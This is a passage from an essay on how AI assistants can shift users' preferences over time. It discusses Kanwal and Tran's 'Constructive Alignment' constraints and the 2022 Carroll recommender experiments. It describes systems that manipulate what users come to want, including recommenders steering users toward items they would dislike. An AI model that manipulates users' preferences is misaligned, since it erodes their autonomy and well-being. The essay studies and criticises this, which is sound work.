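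Adaptation over several months could make the last of these assumptions false. If repeated soothing led the woman to value it at 9.5 instead of 8, the horizon she needed would rise from 5 interactions to 20. Using the system would have made it harder for her to steer, and if the value reached 10, she would no longer want to steer it.

A setting requires less foresight, because she can choose candour once, on a day when she feels well. But she can also turn it off on a bad evening, when candour is least welcome. Regular breaks may achieve less than people hope. Suppose she repeats a cycle of using the assistant daily for three weeks and then ringing her friend daily for one week. Under the simple rule with a = 0.05, the friend would still register as about −1.8 at the end of each week without the assistant. But a break can show her what she has stopped doing, as the two-week withdrawal trial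 did for people who went back to asking relatives for recipes.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* would make developers and institutions, rather than users, responsible for how users' preferences change. It treats alignment as a control problem where the controlled state includes the user's beliefs and preferences as well as the outside world. It divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system should improve the user's well-being within five constraints. The last column of the table, which applies these constraints to the woman, is not from the paper.

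| Constraint | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her layers of preference do not conflict too much | She ends the conflict by deciding that friendship never mattered |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she does not regret how things went | She looks back with her new standard |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | The baseline may be a poor one |
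| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow | Her standard can rise without any factual error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | It may keep the wrong options open |

Epistemic integrity seems the most promising of the five, because outsiders can check facts without relying on her standards. It would apply if the assistant encouraged her to believe, wrongly, that her friend had become self-absorbed. It would also let an assistant tell Joan that most husbands do not hit their wives, since Kanwal and Tran allow a system to correct errors when the evidence is reliable.

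A less obvious problem with bounded influence is that it restricts lasting changes most, and these are what good teachers aim for. The limit applies to the sum of the gaps from the baseline at every step. Suppose the limit is 10, and an AI music tutor moves a pupil's taste by 0.1 and then has no further effect. If the change lasts, it uses up the whole limit in 100 steps, even if the pupil is glad of it. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, which would help, but each kind of use would then need its own baseline.

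Critics can object that managing people's preferences over time is a form of control. A company that decides which changes are acceptable, and trains its system accordingly, has considerable power over what its users come to want. Kanwal and Tran answer that AI systems influence preferences anyway, so it is better to state the limits openly than to leave them implicit in a product's design. They concede that their five constraints are not the only correct ones, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, someone has to decide that a person's preferences need changing.

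Their answer is a good defence of setting limits but a weaker defence of steering people towards better preferences, because steering requires a detailed model of what each user believes, what she wants and what would change her mind. A company can use such a model to manipulate her as well as protect her. In the 2022 experiments, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with and without the penalty on the same learned model of users. The recommender trained without the penalty again led users to items they would have disliked by their natural preferences, scoring −1.83.

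Companies can protect users' standards to some extent without modelling individuals. A developer can stop training on return visits without a theory of what the woman should want. It can look for side effects by studying a sample of users who agree to take part. BITE, for example, keeps browsing history on the user's own computer and asks their permission before sharing the part between a conversation and its outcome. If standards were shifting in the sample, the developer could change the training for everyone without tracking everyone's preferences.
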